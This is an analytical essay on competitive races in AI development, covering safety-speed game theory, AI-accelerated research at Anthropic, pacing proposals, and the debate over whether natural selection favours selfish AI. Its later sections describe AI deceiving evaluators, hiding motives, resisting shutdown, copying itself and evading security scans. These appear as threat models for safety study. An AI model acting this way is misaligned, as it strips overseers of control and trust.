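Developers compete for customers, and some also race to be the first to build a much stronger system. A developer can build one sooner with better researchers, more computing power or fewer safety checks, so the winner may have neither the best researchers nor the safest system.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

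Suppose µ is 1 and two teams each think the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. Neither knows its own skill or its rival's. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of building a working AI. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.8, it wins 68% of the time and builds a working AI 54% of the time. That gives its rival a reason to take fewer precautions too, and both keep cutting until their safety levels reach 0.5. Each still wins half the time, but its chance of building a working AI has fallen to 25%.

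The chance of disaster depends on the number of teams, what they know and how much skill matters. A higher µ makes skill matter more, because a team can never gain more than one point by giving up safety. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Whose skill teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
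| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because it lets teams work out when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to take more risks to stay ahead. Less hostility makes the race safer. If teams minded a rival's success only half as much, two teams with no information would take full precautions even when µ is 1.

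The most skilled team wins in every case in the table, because no rival overtakes it by cutting back on safety. The race therefore rewards skill at building AI, but makes the winning system less safe.

### When developers copy the winners

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied a race in which developers copy more successful rivals. Unsafe developers work faster but risk a setback that costs them everything they have gained. Suppose they work 1.5 times as fast, the risk is 60% and the prize is worth 100. Payoffs are per unit of time, so finishing sooner is worth proportionally more. In a short race, where the prize matters far more than any income along the way, one developer's average payoff is:

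| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 60 | 30 |

If half the developers are safe, they average 25 and the unsafe ones average 45. Developers copy those who earn more, so unsafe development spreads until everyone earns 30 instead of the 50 they would earn if all were safe. When unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, safe development is better for the group if the risk is above 33%, but selection favours it only if the risk is above 78%. If they work *s* times as fast, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).

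When the risk is below 33%, developers as a group do better by taking it. But Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' own payoffs, so harm to the public could justify precautions at a lower risk. In long races, where income earned along the way matters more than the prize, safe developers did better even at a 60% risk.

Later versions of the model added penalties. Punishing all unsafe development discouraged it even where the risk was low and the group would have benefited, according to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022). Punishing only developers that had voluntarily promised to be safe and then broke that promise mostly avoided this problem.

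In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race on 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but raised the player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

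Players were no more cautious at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The strongest predictor was the opponent's last move. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice were almost twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence was weaker. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance.

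### Can rivals slow down together?

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose a safety level only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible.

Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race, and by 10% if both advance only as fast as safety research. If they start level with safety research, the two firms together do better at the slower pace when racing carries a risk of disaster above 10% a year, but they may still race. Both race when the risk is low, and only the slower pace is stable when it is high. In between, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

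While firms are pacing, the one ahead eventually pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, so its lead does not keep growing. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger, but the teams in their model could not respond to what rivals did.

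*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that racing is always in a competitor's interest. It argues that racing increases the risks to the racer and makes opponents more likely to race. Both arguments are theoretical and depend on firms taking the danger seriously.

### Using the best model to build the next one

A developer may benefit from a very capable model even if customers prefer cheaper ones. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, August 2026) relays a Financial Times report of weak demand for Anthropic's strongest model. But Anthropic can also use its models in its own research, where developing the next model sooner may be worth far more than it costs to run the current one.

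Suppose two developers each need 12 months to build their next model. One uses each new model to cut the time needed to build the next by 20%, so its second takes 9.6 months and its third 7.7. It finishes five models in about 40 months, while its rival takes 60. The advantage would be smaller if a shortage of computing power delayed experiments, because better code does not remove that shortage.

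Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). The article also reports a 45-fold increase in productivity since 2024, measured by the amount of code the company produces per engineer. Research may have sped up far less, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

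Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic based this estimate on about 15,000 research tasks collected from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, which it sorted into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

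Claude did not work fully autonomously on anything Anthropic measured, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reported that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. The ratings of Claude's involvement depend on its own judgement, and they don't measure how much faster the work went. If the 26% of the work that Claude led took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the work that people and Claude did together.

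METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had better evidence on speed. It spent about 11 weeks from mid-August examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A summary by Globaia adds that METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and that it attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI. On those figures, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

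This roughly matches Anthropic's August risk report, which said AI had made research significantly faster but had probably not doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). However, outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey that was too small and too poorly framed to show much about risk.

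There is little comparable evidence from other developers. In November, OpenAI published a history of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This tracks the models' progress but not how much AI contributed to it. If AI speeds up every leading developer equally, the race goes faster but nobody gains an advantage. Rivals can also use models that a developer sells, so the advantage may be greatest for a developer that keeps its best model to itself.

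### Reaching the customer

Many people use AI through another company's product, such as the design program Canva, and never choose the model behind it. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies how competing platforms choose models for their users. In one example with two equally large groups of users, model 1 scores 0.90 with group A and 0.35 with group B, while model 2 scores 0.85 and 0.80.

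Model 2 is much better on average, but two competing platforms will not both choose it. If one offers model 2, the other can choose model 1, which scores higher with group A, a large group, and win all of that group's users. Its payoff is then 0.45, compared with about 0.41 if both offer model 2 and share the users.

Suppose a third model is then released that scores 0.91 with group A and 0.77 with group B. It has the highest average, and both platforms adopt it. This time the most capable model wins, but group B loses access to model 2, and the average quality users receive falls from 0.85 to 0.84.

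Users in this example always switch to whichever platform suits them best. Real customers also stay with a product because of contracts, habit or attachment, as some did with GPT-4o, which makes it harder for a developer with a better model to attract them.

### Money and computing power

Capability can help a developer raise money. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a cycle in which revenue pays for computing power, which helps produce better models and more revenue. Willison notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, even though the company was struggling to attract users to its best model.

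Money can also make up for less skill. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. A poorer team would then have to be twice as productive to keep up with a rival that has four times its computing power.

Serving customers, research into stronger models and safety research all need the same chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool". Soni reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Safety's share of the research effort may have been higher, because the company counted work as capability work if it helped capability and safety equally, and because safety research often needs less computing power.

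### Courts and governments

A court can penalise a developer for harm that its customers didn't consider when they chose its product. Character.AI, which offered AI companions, faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users and announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits may not have been the main cause of the bankruptcy.

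In a case like this, a more capable companion might be better at recognising a user in danger, but it might also be better at making users depend on it. The legal risk depends on how the developer uses that capability and whom it allows to use the product.

Governments can penalise capability directly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. This put the most capable models at a disadvantage for 19 days. If a model's sales halved every twelve weeks, roughly the rate at which a frontier model's share of revenue usually falls, missing its first 19 days would cost it about 15% of its lifetime sales.

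The withdrawal was temporary, so it reduced the reward for capability but didn't remove it. A developer that expects more such orders might still gain by releasing a weaker model to customers and using its strongest one internally, unless the government also restricts internal use.

### Trying to change what the race rewards

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. More than 1,300 people had signed it by late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow improvements in capability so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the call.

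METR's assessment of the same period found that Anthropic was speeding up. The race models would predict this, since a developer that slows down alone gives up its chance of winning but avoids only part of the danger. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly when one lab restrains itself, so the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone.

Gan estimates that three racing labs would take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule limiting the computing power that every lab can use for capability research would extend this to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

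The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that safety research keeps reducing the danger during the extra months. The model is more useful for explaining why labs race. In it, neither impatience nor the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger explains such a fast race, so most of the pressure must come from the prize for finishing first. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule.

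On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It does not limit speed, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. The controls could still make the race safer, but in Gan's model, racing would carry a 54% chance of catastrophe even if every lab spent a quarter of its computing power on safety.

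In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would reduce the reward for keeping a strong model for internal use. A 75-day wait adds about 20% to a 12-month development cycle but about 50% to a five-month one, so it would slow developers proportionally more as AI sped up their work.

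OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's own figures, but pointed out that pretraining loss leaves out the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A developer at the limit could therefore keep making its model more capable through later training, and a limit on loss alone would reward the developer best at that training.

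Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Suppose a law requires $20 million of outside testing for each new model. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in July, but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million a year. If the start-up's models are too weak to be dangerous, the law keeps out a competitor without making anyone safer.

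The objection is stronger against costly procedures than against a limit on capability. A limit stops the leader first and lets others catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and a law could exempt developers whose models are far below it. Even so, a limit could benefit established developers. Once several companies had reached it, none of them could win customers with a more capable model. They would have to compete on price, reliability and distribution, and those that already had the most customers would start with an advantage.

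## How far does natural selection predict what will happen to AI?

In the race models, competition pushes developers to take risks, but people still decide which systems to build and copy. Hendrycks argues that competition could gradually take that decision away from them. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's efforts to make AI safe.
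2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense, although it does not know it is cheating.

The first premise is largely about capability. Companies adopt the agents that work best, give them more decisions to make, and stop checking the agents' work after months without a mistake. Companies that refuse fall behind. The second premise is about motives, and it does not follow from the first, because a company could choose the most capable agent every time and still end up with an obedient one.

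Hendrycks connects capability and motives by arguing that scruples limit an agent's options. An agent told never to break the law will sometimes earn less than one told not to get caught. Owners are also more likely to retire an agent that is easy to switch off than one the whole business depends on.

Suppose 10% of agents break rules when they can get away with it, and owners make 5% more copies of them each month than of honest agents. After five years, the rule-breakers make up about two-thirds of the population. But if staff also catch and delete 6% of the rule-breakers each month, their share falls to about 5%. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on how many rule-breakers people catch and whether people keep the power to delete them.

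### Cowen's request for a model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had reached such an alarming conclusion without a formal model. Cowen wanted a model in which people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least at first, and can also use principal-agent contracts. These contracts reward an agent for results so that it gains by serving its employer.

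Both assumptions make selfish AI less likely without ruling it out. Users liked GPT-4o's flattery, but it did not always serve their interests. A contract works only if the agent responds to the reward.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, developed a model in which AI programs design their successors and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. That amount is the program's fitness, *f*. If *Q*ₙₘ is the probability that program *m* designs program *n*, the amount of program *n* in the next generation is

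*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*).

Average fitness does not have to rise in this model, because a successful program can design poor successors. Suppose program A has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After three generations, A's line has 4 members and B's has 8. In the long run, this kind of selection rewards skill at designing successors more than skill at the current task.

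Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself.

A program can have high fitness without being honest, though. Suppose evaluators score programs on ability but can't tell when deception has raised a score. A program with 7 points from real ability and 3 from deception would beat an honest one with 9, and a program with 9 from ability and 3 from deception would beat both. Selection would therefore increase capability and deception together. Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement to decide which programs to copy, which would help where such tests exist.

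*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI reproduction as depending on whether people return the help they receive. Selection can then favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either behaviour alone.

### Does AI development resemble domestication?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but deny that this is enough to predict selfishness. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces, which places evolving populations along several scales instead of dividing them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. The scales include how accurately offspring copy their parents, how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck, and whether small changes have small effects on fitness.

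For AI, Boudry and Friederich think the most important scale is how far intelligent selectors guide the process. These examples show how much it can vary:

| | Source of variation | What determines which variants multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Wild bacteria | Random mutation, genes from other bacteria | Survival and growth |
| Pedigree dogs | Mutation, mixing of parents' genes | Breeders' choices |
| Commercial AI agents | Mostly engineers' deliberate changes | Developers' and customers' choices |
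| AI that copies itself unsupervised | Copying errors, changes the AI makes | Success at getting computing power |

Hendrycks's examples of selfishness come mainly from wild animals, but breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich expect developers, customers and regulators to select similarly against selfish AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that selection favours submissive AI, but warns that such AI may confirm people's delusions instead of trying to dominate them.

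Domesticated does not mean safe. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AI while keeping full control of its copying.

Boudry and Friederich also dispute that competition must make a technology more dangerous. Flying and nuclear power became safer, partly because of regulation. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and engineers understand its inner workings less well. Customers hear about plane crashes, but they may never find out that an agent got them a bad price.

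A sufficiently intelligent AI might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfish motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would already have to be selfish to do this, so selection would not explain where the selfishness came from. Their reply defends their view of evolution but does not remove the danger, because an AI could also deceive its breeders to protect an unselfish goal acquired in training.

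Boudry and Friederich concede that they would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources over many generations. They compare such systems to domestic animals that have gone feral. Even then, selection might not be blind, because intelligent systems could plan their own evolution.

### The exchange in PNAS

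Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, whose paper on evolvable AI appeared in *PNAS* in April 2026, doubt that domestication is a reassuring comparison. Farmers select animals for traits such as milk yield, which do not help the animals escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and evade control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. A developer who succeeds in breeding more capable AI could therefore lose control of it.

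Boudry replied in a short commentary in the journal. The longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But an agent with access to the internet and a bank account has more ways to use its intelligence against its owner than a chess program, which can only choose moves.

Müller's team had also argued that anyone can copy and modify open-weight models, so their evolution looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, even when many people do it. Medieval farmers developed crop varieties without a central plan, and they selected for different traits because their preferences differed. If a platform selects agents that keep users hooked, the harm comes from the platform's pursuit of profit, as with cigarettes.

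Müller's team and Boudry disagree about how close current research is to an ecosystem. Müller's team cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Boudry thinks the system is still far from feral AI, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring.

Müller and colleagues stress in their reply that breeders can overlook rare catastrophic failures. Suppose an agent fails catastrophically once in 10,000 tasks. A developer that tests it on 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If copies of the agent then handle 100,000 tasks a day, the developer should expect ten catastrophic failures a day. The developer would have to run about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure in advance.

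Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour, without understanding genetics. But unlike a single dog that bites without warning, thousands of copies of a model can fail in the same way on the same day.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle tends to ignore what people lose by going without a technology. For example, opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of fossil fuels, whose pollution killed people. Even so, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree mainly about how urgent the danger is and how far regulation should go beyond such a ban.

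Müller and colleagues note that AI models have already copied themselves in tests. They do not consider this evolution, but they think it could allow a move from selection by people, as in breeding, to selection by the environment, as in an ecosystem.

Rana and Singh want regulators to be able to measure how close a system is to that point. They would assess five properties:

- whether it can copy itself or start new agents;
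- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting its prompt;
- whether rewards, tests or market success favour some variants over others;
- whether it has access to the internet, cloud computing, robots or company systems.

Rana and Singh propose that developers keep records of each agent's ancestry, including its prompts and memories. They would also bar agents from obtaining cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision.

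Most of these properties are already common. Engineers copied and revised the prompts of the insurance company's agents, and the agents competed on cost and complaints and used company databases. They lacked only the ability to copy themselves. A regulator that counted properties would flag many ordinary business agents, so unsupervised copying should probably count the most. Rana and Singh do not give numerical limits for the five properties.

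### Harm without selfishness

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao argue in *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026) that evolving AI could be dangerous without being selfish. Pilgrim and colleagues cite the paper among warnings about AI evolution.

The silent calculators in the arithmetic market gave wrong answers without any plan to profit at anyone's expense, which supports the general point. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the outcome to the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks describes. A company that screened its agents for selfish motives could therefore miss the problem.

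An AI agent does not need great intelligence to cause harm. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate mammals far more complex than itself. A simple agent that copies itself efficiently could likewise use up computing power and electricity that people need.

### What breeders reward

Under breeder selection, capability spreads if people can measure it and will pay for it. *DarwinX* (2026), by researchers at Salesforce, describes a system that evolves the software around a coding model but leaves the model unchanged. Variants that score well survive. The researchers designed the process and its fitness measure, so they are breeders in Müller and colleagues' terms, although they call the process natural selection.

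One obstacle they describe is that a change can make an agent better at one kind of task but worse at another. A company that tested only the first kind would copy the change, and its agents would score better on its tests but perhaps become less capable overall.

Breeders may also have no use for more capability. Farmers wanted milk, meat and docile animals, and cattle ended up with smaller brains than their wild ancestors. Similarly, a company that wants cheap invoice processing may choose a weaker agent even if it can measure capability perfectly. Evolutionary theory alone can't predict which agents will spread, because that also depends on what buyers want and what they check.

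### What spreads when nobody controls copying

In an open ecosystem, an agent can spread without being useful to anyone. Intelligence helps only if it leads to more copies, and a large model may have few places to run.

A small agent that runs on many computers can spread faster than a large one that runs on few, as long as enough computers are easy to break into. Suppose two agents copy themselves, and each copy tries 1,000 computers a day. The small agent can run on 900 of them and gets into one in 300 of those, so each copy makes three more a day. The large agent can run on only ten but gets into one in ten of those, so each copy makes one more a day. After a week, a single small agent has become 16,384 and a single large one has become 128. If better security then cuts the small agent's success rate to one in 3,000, each copy makes only 0.3 new ones a day, and the large agent spreads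 faster.

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing counterpart to feral AI. They show that a program can spread widely without being intelligent. The Slammer worm of 2003 was only 376 bytes long, yet it infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes.

But Slammer did not evolve. A person wrote it, and its copies were identical. Boudry and Friederich consider most computer viruses marginal cases of natural selection because they multiply without mutating. These cases therefore show that small programs can spread fast, but not which programs would win after thousands of generations of evolution. Tierra's parasites are better evidence that evolution can favour short programs, though they lived in a simulation and needed more complex hosts. An AI agent that could redesign itself would have a source of variation that most viruses lack, and it would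 need considerable capability to do so.

Boudry has another reason to find the history of computer viruses reassuring. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have caught up each time, and decades of this contest have not led to a catastrophe. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but expects feral AI to face obedient AI working for the defenders. If so, self-copying agents could increase defenders' demand for capable AI, even if the agents themselves were simple.

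Attempts to remove self-copying agents would also favor the ones that evade removal. Suppose one in 1,000 agents can hide from a security scan, and each scan deletes 99% of the rest. The share that can hide rises from 0.1% to 9% after one scan and 91% after two. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in much the same way. Because of this effect, Müller's team wants humans to have complete control over copying. The trait that spreads could be sophisticated deception or just a file name that the scan overlooks.

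### Where the biological analogy fails

Biological mutations are random, and most of them reduce fitness. A species can therefore do better with a moderately successful design that tolerates mutations than with an excellent one that almost any mutation ruins. Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth rate of a population around a peak in fitness:

*f* × (2 / (2 + *ν* + √(*ν*² + 4*ν*)))^(*d*/2).

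Here *f* is the fitness of the best design, *d* is the number of traits that vary, and *ν* is the square of the ratio of the typical mutation size to the width of the peak. If two traits vary, a design with fitness 10 and a narrow peak (*ν* = 1) grows by a factor of 3.8 per generation, while one with fitness 6 and a wide peak (*ν* = 0.1) grows by a factor of 4.4 and takes over.

Genetic mutations are random, but engineers can often predict which changes will ruin a design and avoid them. A fragile but excellent AI system can therefore survive where a fragile organism would not. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, so a harmful trait might appear or disappear in a single version rather than gradually over many generations.

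AI agents can also inherit what earlier agents learned, which lets traits spread without selection. If 1,000 agents share a memory and one saves a mistaken rule, all 1,000 may follow it the next day without any agent having to outperform the others first.

Finally, AI developers copy parts from one another, such as a training method or a tool. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection explains less when lineages mix in this way. They note that bacteria also pass genes between lineages, so biology offers a partial parallel. Antibiotic resistance can spread this way, so selection still acts on the useful gene even when it no longer favours one family of bacteria.

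Suppose one line of agents makes up 1% of the market and develops a skill that makes it grow 10% faster each month than its rivals. If nobody can copy the skill, the line will have half the market after about four years. If every rival copies it after two months, the whole market has the skill, but the line that invented it has grown to only 1.2% of the market. Evolutionary theory could then correctly predict that a skill will spread but be little help in predicting whose agents will benefit from it.
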